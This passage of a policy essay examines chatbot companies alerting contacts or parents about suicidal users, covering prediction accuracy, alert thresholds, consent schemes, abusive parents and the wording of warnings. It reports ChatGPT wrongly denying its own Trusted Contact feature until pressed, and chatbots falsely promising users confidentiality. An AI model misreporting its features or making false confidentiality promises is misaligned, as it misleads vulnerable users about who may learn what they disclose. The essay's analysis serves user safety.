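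Tests on simulated conversations can understate how many flags would be wrong in real use. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a safety system from the health company Sword Health on conversations between a chatbot and an AI playing a patient. The system flagged 92% of the risky conversations and 15% of the safe ones, and 92% of its flags were right. But about three quarters of the conversations contained a risk of harm to the patient or others. In a service where one user in several hundred is at risk, a far smaller share of the system's flags would be right.

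### Predicting who will attempt suicide

All this is about whether a system can recognise that someone has written about suicidal plans. Predicting whether that person will attempt suicide is much harder. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

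*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of such algorithms, covering 35 million records. The strength of a prediction can be measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of real cases that the algorithm flags divided by the share of other people it flags. The algorithms averaged between 6.5 and 9.9 for suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, while the illustrative system above has a ratio of 900 for signs of planning.

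With a ratio of 10, the chance that a flagged person is a real case depends almost entirely on how common the outcome is in the group:

| Outcome within a year | How common it is | Chance for a flagged person |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Self-harm in the general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
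| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

These are chances over a whole year, but the decision to tell someone is usually about the next few days. Fewer people harm themselves in a shorter period, so a smaller share of predictions of self-harm are correct. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but 2.1% do so in the first four weeks.

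Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate to screen people or to decide who gets treatment, and no better than the questionnaires that clinicians already use. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. The researchers recommend assessing the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering them all follow-up care, instead of reserving help for those marked as high-risk.

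*Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports that algorithms predicting suicide attempts by teenagers had an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.84. The AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher risk score to a random person who attempted suicide than to a random person who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. But the AUC doesn't account for how rare attempts are, so even if a system has a high AUC, most of its flags can still be wrong.

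Clinicians do no better than the algorithms. Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, studied 1,818 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with psychiatric problems. About 13% attempted suicide within a month. The clinicians' predictions had an AUC of 0.67 for that month and 0.60 for six months. The comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians, because the researchers asked them how likely an attempt would be without treatment, and many patients presumably did get treatment. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a review in which clinicians recognised only 31% of the patients who later harmed themselves, and wrongly expected self-harm from 15% of the others.

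Patients' answers to a questionnaire predicted attempts better, with an AUC of 0.76 for attempts within one month. The best models combined these answers with medical records. When Nock and colleagues set a model to catch two thirds of the attempts, about 30% of the patients it marked as high-risk attempted suicide that month. That is more than twice the rate in the whole group, but most of the marked patients made no attempt.

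The result matters for the argument about silence because the best single source of information was what patients chose to reveal. If alerts make people less honest, a company loses some conversations and also becomes worse at judging the risk in those that remain. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that, as users learn to write more cautiously, the false alerts in *a* rise and the useful ones in *r* fall.

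These results don't establish how well a chatbot company can predict suicide attempts. Most of the algorithms used medical records, insurance claims and national registers, whereas a chatbot has what the person wrote that night, which may better predict an attempt in the next few hours. But OpenAI and Meta don't seem to have published how many of the users they flagged later attempted suicide, and they would struggle to find out.

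### Psychologists disagree about when to tell parents

Even if a company knew a user's suicide risk exactly, it would still have to decide how much risk justifies telling someone else. Psychologists make this decision as part of their job, and they often disagree.

In an Australian survey, *Adolescents, Risk Behaviour and Confidentiality*, 264 psychologists each read 68 versions of a story about a 15-year-old boy and decided whether they would tell his parents. The versions varied what he did, from smoking and stealing to suicidal behaviour, and how intensely, how often and for how long he did it. The psychologists reached a consensus to tell the parents in 16% of cases and not to tell them in 41%, and were substantially divided in the other 43%. In the cases about suicide, they agreed that some of the behaviour was a reason to tell the parents, agreed that some was not, and were divided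 on the rest.

The psychologists agreed most, at 96%, that a parent should know if the boy said he had attempted suicide more than once in the past month. Australian guidelines allow psychologists to breach confidentiality to prevent an "immediate and specified risk of harm". Rony Duncan, who led the research, said in Murdoch Children's Research Institute's *Psychologists often disagree on confidentiality breaches, study finds* that different psychologists might understand those words differently. OpenAI's phrase "serious safety concern" is at least as vague.

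The Australian survey built on research by Rae and his colleagues, who had taken up the same question in *Adolescent health risk behavior* (2002) and had also asked 74 American psychologists to rate 13 considerations from 1 (extremely unimportant) to 5 (extremely important). *Breaching Confidentiality with Adolescent Clients* (Duncan, Williams and Knowles, 2011) put the same 13 to Australian psychologists, who gave nearly identical ratings. In Australia the intensity of the behaviour scored 4.64 and its apparent seriousness 4.62, while avoiding disruption to the therapy scored only 3.25. The psychologists therefore seem to share priorities but still reach different decisions about the same boy.

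The lower score for therapy suggests that they worried more about missing a danger than about losing a client's trust. That may be reasonable for a therapist, who can rebuild trust at the next session, but a chatbot company may have more reason to worry that users will stop confiding in its chatbot.

Of the psychologists, 167 also added considerations of their own. The most common, from 43 of them, was how the family would respond. Another 25 asked whether the young person would tell the parents without a breach. A reviewer reading a chat often can't guess either of these. In the Areias study, five psychologists agreed well on whether a simulated conversation contained a risk, but only moderately on whether the chatbot's response, such as asking about safety or giving a helpline number, was appropriate. They could easily disagree more about whether to message a parent.

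### Low, high and graded thresholds

Suppose that false alerts and silence could be kept separate. The company should then tell someone whenever the expected benefit of an alert exceeds its expected harm. If *p* is the chance that the person is in serious danger, that means *p* × *b* must be greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, or

*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*).

If a correct alert has a benefit of 10 and a false one a harm of 1, as assumed earlier, the company should send an alert whenever the chance that it is correct is above one in 11. This would justify alerts in many doubtful cases, including the unreviewed flags in the example above, 47% of which are wrong. If the harm of a false alert were 5, the chance would have to exceed one in three.

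Silence is a reason to set the threshold higher still, because a lower one can also stop people from confiding when the company would never have sent an alert about them. Suppose 10% of the same 1,000 users are silent. Lowering the threshold would produce ten more useful alerts and 50 more false ones if nobody else held back, which looks like a good trade. But the whole gain disappears if the change increases the silent share to just 12.5%.

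| Threshold | Who sets off an alert | Who is most likely to fall silent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Anyone who clearly mentions suicide, even in passing | People with passing thoughts who fear an over-reaction |
| High | People who seem likely to attempt suicide within hours or days | People with a definite plan who don't want anyone to stop them |
| Graded | Only people in the most danger, after the chatbot has asked questions and offered other steps | People with a definite plan, and some who see each question as a step towards an alert |

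Alerting others at a low level of risk would reach some people whom a higher threshold would miss, including those who make a plan only after the conversation ends. But most people with suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide, so most of the people it could silence are in little immediate danger. Like some of Blanchard's therapy clients, they may hide passing thoughts for fear of an over-reaction. They would then lose a place to talk, and if the thoughts later became a plan, they might already be used to hiding them.

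A company cannot safely ignore passing thoughts of suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz describe suicide risk as ranging from a passive wish to be dead, through planning, to an attempt, and note that a person can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation. They also report a debate over whether clinicians should label people by risk at all. People who never expressed their suicidal thoughts may be labelled low-risk and then act on them, while those labelled high-risk may suffer harm in psychiatric care after the danger has passed.

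A high threshold produces fewer false alerts and gives people with passing thoughts less to fear, provided they know about it and believe it. But the remaining alerts all concern people with the strongest reason to hide. Users who know the exact rule can also stay just below the threshold, much as Bentley and colleagues' participants tended to do when they lowered a rating. If strong suicidal intent comes and goes within hours, a company that waits for clear signs and then spends an hour on review may tell someone too late.

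Graded thresholds are meant to avoid this choice by changing the response with the risk. A chatbot could keep talking to someone with passing thoughts, help a user at greater risk call a friend, and have the company tell a contact only if the danger seems serious and the user won't reach out. Calling the police or an ambulance would be the last resort. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest testing something similar, in which the chatbot asks what makes it hard to contact a person, explains what a proposed connection would involve and helps the user choose a step they can manage.

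Crisis lines offer some support for this, since their counsellors often reduce the danger by talking and so avoid sending help. But extra questions don't always improve the decision. *Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury* describes a research team that phoned parents without first reassessing the young person, because what the young person said had rarely changed the decision. Each extra step also gives someone with a plan another chance to deny it. A graded system also has to sort users into several levels of risk, but psychologists reading the same simulated conversation in the Areias study often disagreed about when the risk began. In a quarter of the cases where more than one of them saw a risk, they placed its start more than one exchange apart.

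These difficulties are smaller when a mistake does less harm. If a chosen friend gets a mistaken message, the likely result is an awkward phone call. The same message to a parent can do much more damage. The paper on research with adolescents warns that telling a parent may increase the risk of suicide where the relationship is already bad, and advises contacting a therapist or doctor instead. By the arithmetic above, a company should be surer that a user is at risk before it alerts a parent than before it alerts a chosen friend, unless alerts help teenagers much more than they help adults. Meta's decision to alert parents even when a teenager's intent is ambiguous is therefore hard to justify without evidence that false alarms to parents do little harm.

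## What to tell users and whose consent to seek

A company that has chosen a threshold for alerting others still has to decide how clearly to tell users about it. A clear warning may stop some people from writing about suicide. If the company says little, more people will confide at first, but they will have a false belief about who might find out.

A company can't keep a policy of alerting other people secret for long. A friend or parent who receives an alert learns that the company reads some conversations, and will probably mention it to the user. Journalists also write about these alerts, and California requires operators of companion chatbots to publish their crisis protocols.

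Suppose, with invented figures, that a plain warning deters 10% of the people who would otherwise have disclosed. A hidden policy deters only people who find out about it, but it deters 30% of them, because they also feel deceived. The hidden policy then deters fewer people overall only while less than a third of users know about it. If it deters half of those who find out, that threshold falls to a fifth.

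Nobody has measured these percentages for a chatbot. But some minors in treatment who had learned by chance of a breach of confidentiality began telling their therapists "strategic" stories, and pupils in Ford and colleagues' trial were more willing to return to a doctor who admitted that confidentiality had limits than to one who did not mention it. So it is not clear that keeping quiet about alerts is the better policy, even for a company that cares only about how many people disclose. Keeping quiet also prevents users from consenting to something that could change their lives.

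### Four times to tell users

| Design | Who would see it | Whom it might silence |
|---|---|---|
| A clause in the terms of service | Almost nobody, apart from people who go looking for it | Few at first, then people who learn of the alerts elsewhere and feel deceived |
| A plain warning at sign-up | Every new user, most of whom are not suicidal | People who already expect to write about suicide, if they remember the warning |
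| A notice when signs of risk first appear | Users who have written something worrying, including many in no danger | People with passing thoughts, and people who were about to say more |
| A notice just before an alert | Only users about whom the company may tell someone | Few in that conversation, but some in later ones |

A clause in the terms of service protects the company better than it informs the user. Even documents that therapists write for their own clients are hard to read. The systematic review *Confidentiality and informed consent in counselling and psychotherapy* (Lamont-Mills, Christensen and Moses, 2018) describes a study of consent forms used by American psychologists. The study rated 94% of the forms as difficult, and 82% required a final-year high school reading level, about three years above the American average at the time. Most clients who signed them probably didn't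 fully understand what they had agreed to.

A warning at sign-up reaches people while they are calm and can still choose another service. Existing users won't see it unless the company shows it to them separately. Someone who opens an account for help with homework may barely notice a line about suicide, and may have forgotten it if they become suicidal a year later.

Of the four notices, the one given at the first signs of risk is the most relevant to the person reading it, but it may also silence the most people. *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau* (Mayer, 2002) describes a telephone survey by Frey in which interviewers reminded some people during the call that their answers were confidential. Those people left more questions unanswered than the others, though the difference was significant only for questions about income. The reminder was meant to reassure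 people, but it seems to have made them think about the risk just before a sensitive question. A reminder that someone may be told could have a stronger effect. Still, the notice comes before the user has said everything, so they can decide how much more to reveal, as Childline wants children to be able to do.

Therapists disagree about this timing too. Lamont-Mills and colleagues describe interviews with 24 mental health professionals who worked in German and Swiss prisons. Most explained the limits of confidentiality in the first session. One thought that, with clients whom a court had ordered into therapy, a therapist had to build trust before discussing how they might breach it.

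ChatGPT shows adults a notice just before a possible alert to their contact. The notice lets the user call the contact first, and few adults in Bentley and colleagues' phone study changed their answers after a similar message. But if this is the only warning, it comes too late, because the user learns the rule after it has begun to apply to them. It also tells someone who doesn't want to be stopped that a friend may soon intervene.

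The strongest combination of these designs is probably a short warning at sign-up, repeated every year, and a notice before any alert. In between, the chatbot should answer truthfully whenever a user asks who might find out. That gives a worried user the same information as a notice at the first signs of risk, without raising the subject with everyone who mentions feeling hopeless.

A chatbot can undo a careful warning by promising confidentiality in the middle of a conversation, because the user will probably believe that promise over a line they read months earlier. Some participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey said that a chatbot had promised them confidentiality. Varadarajan and colleagues recommend that developers state the real limits of a system's privacy and memory and avoid guaranteeing confidentiality.

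### How wording affects what people reveal

Survey researchers have tested the wording of confidentiality statements for decades, mainly to learn whether promising secrecy makes people more willing to answer. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a 1995 meta-analysis by Eleanor Singer and two colleagues, found that stronger promises had no general benefit but helped slightly when the questions were sensitive. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* reports one trial with 25,000 people in which a promise of confidentiality raised the odds of returning a postal questionnaire by about a third, though people who return a form may not have answered it honestly.

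Mayer describes three experiments by Singer, Hippler and Schwarz in which more elaborate promises of confidentiality made people less willing to take part in surveys about ordinary subjects, apparently because they inferred that the questions would be embarrassing or difficult. Mayer concluded that the Census Bureau would do best to give clear, brief assurances and concentrate on earning the public's trust.

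Minor features of the layout seem to matter less. Van der Haer and Meidert (2014), in *Undisclosed privacy. The effect of privacy rights design on response rates*, invited 2,623 first-year students at a German university to an online survey. They varied whether the email gave the privacy terms in full, whether the welcome screen showed them in bold, and whether students had to tick a box to accept them. None of these had a reliable effect alone. Students who got both the long email and the tick-box were more likely to give up than the separate effects would predict, and Van der Haer and Meidert blamed the extra burden. But by my reckoning from their figures—

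a rough one, since the groups were small—about 24% of them gave up, the same share as among students who got the short email and no box. The burden can't have put many people off.

Greater privacy doesn't reliably bring more disclosure either. For *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* (2014), Murdoch, Simon and colleagues mailed a trauma questionnaire to 324 male veterans, randomly assigned to three levels of privacy. The share reporting sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3%, and it was highest at the middle level, not the fully anonymous one. Murdoch and colleagues suspect that the privacy conditions affected which men replied more than how honestly they answered. Only about 65 men in each group replied, so the differences may also be partly due to chance.

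All these studies tested promises that nobody would be told, but a company that sends alerts has to tell users that somebody might be. Two studies of therapy come closer to that situation. *If Its Not Absolutely Confidential, Will Information Be Disclosed* (Nowell and Spruill, 1993) gave people different descriptions of confidentiality in therapy and asked how much they would disclose. People who read about limits were less willing to disclose than people who read a promise of complete secrecy. A detailed account of the limits reduced willingness no more than a brief one did, although a study this small can miss a modest difference.

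*Confidentiality Limits of Managed Care and Clients’ Willingness to Self-Disclose* compared the usual limits on confidentiality with those of managed care, in which American insurers oversee treatment and require therapists to send them information. Clients and potential clients were less willing to disclose under managed care, so how much a therapist shares seems to matter more than how fully the therapist explains it. A chatbot company may lose fewer users by sharing less than by giving a shorter description of what it shares.

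The finding that detail does no extra harm seems to conflict with the finding that elaborate promises arouse suspicion, but the two come from different settings. People reading about therapy already know that the subject will be personal, unlike people asked to take part in an ordinary survey. Opening an account with a general chatbot is more like the survey, and a conversation about wanting to die is more like therapy. That favours showing a few plain lines at sign-up and giving the full explanation to users who ask for it later.

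Some words also mislead people. Lamont-Mills and colleagues describe a study in which most of the adolescents surveyed did not know what confidentiality meant in therapy. Mayer describes research suggesting that adults understand terms such as "privacy" and "disclosure" in different ways. "We may send your sister a message" is harder to misunderstand than "exceptions to confidentiality may apply".

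### Telling people how likely the consequences are

A standard warning lists what a therapist might do but not how often therapists do it. Tucker (2023) argued in *Effect of informed consent on veteran disclosure of suicidality and risk factors* that this can make veterans more hesitant to speak, because it leaves them uncertain about fairly unlikely consequences such as involuntary hospitalisation or losing the right to own a gun. The dissertation tested whether a more realistic explanation would help.

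Tucker and Gonzalez, in *Effect of enhanced informed consent on veteran hesitancy to disclose suicidal ideation*, randomly assigned 133 veterans to watch one of three videos of a simulated consent conversation. The first showed the usual procedure, the second added an explanation meant to give a realistic picture of the consequences, and the third added that explanation and material on trust. Veterans who saw either of the fuller versions were less hesitant to disclose suicidal thoughts and access to firearms, and they trusted the clinician more.

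These veterans were reacting to a clinician on a screen, with nothing at stake, so the result shows only what they said they would do. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, where the consequences were real, many of those who considered hiding their thoughts still feared the police after a detailed explanation of the procedure. Perhaps explaining how rarely a feared outcome happens helps more than explaining the procedure, or perhaps reassurance works less well when the risk is real.

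A company can honestly offer this reassurance only if the consequences are rare and it counts them properly. An average over all users would falsely reassure the people most at risk, as does the rescue rate that 988 quotes for all its calls. A chatbot company should therefore report the share of staff-reviewed conversations that lead it to message a contact, not the rate per user.

### Students who agreed in advance

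Several British universities ask students, while they are well, whether staff may contact someone if they become seriously ill. The University of Bristol introduced its scheme after 11 sudden student deaths in two years, nearly all of which a coroner judged to be suicides, according to The Boar (2019). The Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, says students choose whether to opt in when they register and again at the start of each academic year. The contact can be a parent, a guardian or a friend.

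Take-up was very high. HuffPost UK's *How Bristol University Is Trying To Prevent Student Suicides* reports that 94% of students agreed in the first year and that the university contacted the parents of 36, about one student in 700. *Notifying university students' emergency contacts in mental health emergencies* (2023) found in the university's later records that 91.2% of 29,799 students opted in during 2020 and 90.4% of 31,998 in 2021.

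In an earlier national survey of 14,072 undergraduates, 66% said they would accept a call to their parents in extreme difficulties, 15% would accept one in any circumstances, and 18% never would. The Bristol students were making an actual choice, and more of them consented than these answers suggest, perhaps because they could name somebody other than a parent. Some may also have ticked the box without much thought while filling in other registration forms.

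Many Bristol students couldn't remember whether they had agreed to let the university notify an emergency contact. Linton, Biddle and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers to students opting-in to universities notifying emergency contacts*, surveyed 2,637 of them about six months after registration. A quarter recalled opting in, 18% recalled not opting in, and 54% were unsure. The 18% is three times the share expected from the university's figures. Students who had refused may have been more likely to answer the survey, but some of the 18% had probably opted in and wrongly believed that nobody would be told. Consent that people have forgotten is legally convenient, but it doesn't prepare them for the university contacting someone. This is the best reason for a chatbot company to repeat its warning.

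Students with depression were less likely to opt in. Among those in Linton and colleagues' survey who remembered their choice, 53% of students with moderate or severe symptoms had opted in, compared with 64% of the others. In the 2020 records, students with probable depression had 0.63 times the odds of opting in. If 91.5% of the other students opted in, then about 87% of those with probable depression did too. Students whose gender identity differed from their sex had similarly reduced odds. A scheme that asks everyone can therefore reach most people at higher risk, though it misses a larger share of them than of other people.

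The records show what students chose, but not whether the calls helped. No published study seems to have followed the students whose parents the university contacted, or tested whether the scheme makes students confide less in university staff.

Other universities leave students less choice. The University of Cumbria's *Providing the University with your trusted contact details* requires every student to name a contact each year. The University of York requires an emergency contact but makes a trusted contact optional. York's staff may call the trusted contact before an emergency if they have serious concerns that the student is at significant, imminent risk. York St John University's *Trusted Contacts* describes consent as "dynamic", so a student who agreed at enrolment can change their mind at any time.

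An opt-in may also protect students less than they expect. The University of Bristol's *Request Wellbeing Support* form tells students when they ask for help that staff will always try to discuss it with them before contacting anyone, but in an emergency can contact someone even if the student did not opt in. If the form mentioned only the opt-in, students who refused would reasonably think they had ruled out any such contact.

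Bereaved parents have pressed for wider use of these schemes. Banbury FM, citing The Times, reported that only 28 universities had adopted the programme developed after the death of the Bristol student Ben Murray in 2018. Another 54 used students' emergency details case by case, and only after the students consented. The parents argued that waiting for consent endangers students who have stopped responding to the university. Advance consent is most useful in that situation, because the university can't ask a student who has withdrawn from everyone.

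### Whom an opt-in leaves out

Bristol asks every student, but OpenAI leaves users to find Trusted Contact in the settings. In September 2026 NPR tested how easy the feature was to find. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, already used ChatGPT but had never seen a notice about it, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague then opened a new account on her phone and saw no mention of it. When she asked the chatbot by voice, it first suggested that she was thinking of another app. Only after Chatterjee insisted did it confirm that the feature existed.

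OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when a user types about suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Adoption is probably well below Bristol's 90%, since users who have never heard of the feature can't agree to it.

A crisis is a bad time to set up the feature. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, found the steps simple but thought she might have struggled with them if she had been very upset. The contact also has to accept, and OpenAI recommends talking to the person beforehand, a conversation that a suicidal user may be avoiding. The prevention researcher Holly Wilcox told NPR that companies should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

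People who have been suicidal seem to want such an option. Whiteside's team held focus groups with members of its peer support groups, who liked the idea of choosing someone in advance while they were thinking clearly. But these members had already talked to others about suicide. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expected more reluctance from people who have never told anyone. Many of them believe they are a burden, and she doubted that a chatbot could help them past that belief or choose a contact as well as a trained clinician could.

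Research on students and chatbot users supports Lockman's doubt. Bristol students' most common reason for not opting in was that they didn't want their contact to worry, mentioned by 53 of the 320 who explained their choice. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 62% of participants had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to burden or worry another person. An opt-in therefore tends to miss people who turned to a chatbot to avoid worrying others.

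Some people have nobody to name as a contact. Two in five participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' study said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. Bristol students wrote that their parents were dead, that their family was abusive, or that their only nominated person was a scholarship provider who might withdraw the money. Others had family abroad who spoke no English and could do little except worry. For such users, a trained counsellor who could join the conversation would be more useful than a reminder to add a contact.

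OpenAI could ask every adult user each year whether to alert a contact if they seem suicidal, with "no" as easy to choose as "yes". This would reach far more people than a hidden setting and, unlike China's rules for companion chatbots, would not compel anyone. Some users would take the question as a sign that OpenAI watches for suicidal talk and would write more guardedly. But those who refused would at least know that no contact would get a message about them.

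### When the parent is the danger

An adult who is afraid of a relative can choose someone else to receive alerts, but a teenager usually can't, because the alerts go to the supervising parent. If that parent is violent, or is the reason the teenager wants to die, the parent will learn from an alert that the teenager has been confiding in someone. Unlinking a ChatGPT account also carries a risk, because the parent is notified and may demand an explanation.

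Some universities have rules for a milder version of this problem. At the University of Bath, at least two senior staff discuss the student's situation before anyone gets in touch with the student's trusted contact. They consider what they know about the student's relationship with that person, and whether sharing information may increase the risk of harm to the student or somebody else. Varadarajan and colleagues similarly advise that a chatbot shouldn't assume a relationship is safe.

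A reviewer at a chatbot company could apply the same test, since a frightened teenager may well have written about the parent in the same conversation. OpenAI and Meta don't seem to describe such a check. If there are signs of abuse, it is safer to withhold the message to the parent and involve someone trained in child protection, or the emergency services if the danger is immediate. Childline already works roughly this way.

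Companies could also let a teenager name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. They would have to hide that choice from parents, because an abusive parent could punish the teenager for it. But secrecy would let a predatory adult persuade a teenager to name them, so companies would need to limit the choice to people whose role they could verify, which would exclude the aunt. Limiting the choice to professionals is therefore easier to justify than leaving it open, though it gives the teenager less control.

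Both approaches have drawbacks. Some parents who could have helped would not learn of the danger, and a teenager who wanted to avoid an alert could invent an accusation. The reviewer would have to decide within an hour, from text alone, which claims to believe. Wrongly dismissing an accusation is the worse mistake, because the teenager may then be alone with the person they fear, who now knows the teenager told someone. If the reviewer wrongly believes an accusation, a professional still learns of the danger.

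### Wording for a truthful warning

An adult service that works much like Trusted Contact could show this at sign-up and once a year:

> You can write about suicidal thoughts here. Mentioning them doesn't by itself make us contact anyone. You can name someone you trust as your contact. If a conversation suggests that you may try to kill yourself soon, our staff may read it. We will tell you before they do. If they think you are in serious danger, they may ask your contact to check on you. They won't pass on what you wrote. You can call your contact yourself first, or tell us why a message to them would be unsafe. We don't call the police or an ambulance, but your contact could. Last year we messaged a contact after [number] in every 100 conversations that our staff read. If you don't name anyone, we won't message anyone. You can change your mind at any time.

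Each sentence must be true of the service that uses it. A company that sometimes calls an ambulance must say so. Meta is building a way to contact emergency services, so it could not use the fourth paragraph as it stands. OpenAI's help page about crisis lines similarly tells users that in rare cases a listener may involve emergency services, but will try to work with the caller first.

| Part of the warning | Evidence for including it |
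|---|---|
| Mentioning suicide doesn't by itself lead to contact | Some of Blanchard's therapy clients hid passing thoughts because they feared an over-reaction |
| What leads to a message, and what it leaves out | Nowell and Spruill found that detail about limits put people off no more than a brief mention |
| The chance to call first | 28 Bristol students who had not opted in preferred to tell their contact themselves, and collaborative breaches did teenagers less harm |
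| The chance to say that a message would be unsafe | Bristol students described abusive relatives and contacts who could harm them |
| The police, and the number of messages | Knorr and Ammerman's participants feared police visits that never came, and realistic explanations made Tucker and Gonzalez's veterans less hesitant |
| Naming nobody, and changing one's mind | Kwesi and colleagues' participants were most willing to use a chatbot that let them delete conversations |
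| Short sentences and a yearly repeat | Elaborate promises made survey respondents wary, and most Bristol students were unsure what they had chosen |

The individual parts have better evidence behind them than the whole, which nobody has tested. McGillivray and colleagues suggest that explaining both why disclosure matters and where confidentiality ends may help young people to speak, and the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy argues that openness about the risks of treatment builds trust, but neither tested that advice. The paragraph about what leads to a message also has a known weakness, because someone who reads that staff look for signs of an attempt "soon" can leave that word out when talking to the chatbot.

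The notice for teenagers can't promise that nobody will be messaged if they don't name a contact. It would have to say that the company may tell the parent linked to the account, that it will speak to the teenager first unless there is no time, and that teenagers who are afraid of that parent should say so, because staff will then contact a child protection professional instead. If the company can't offer that alternative, an honest notice would have to say that it may tell a parent even if home isn't safe, which would give a frightened teenager good reason to stay silent.
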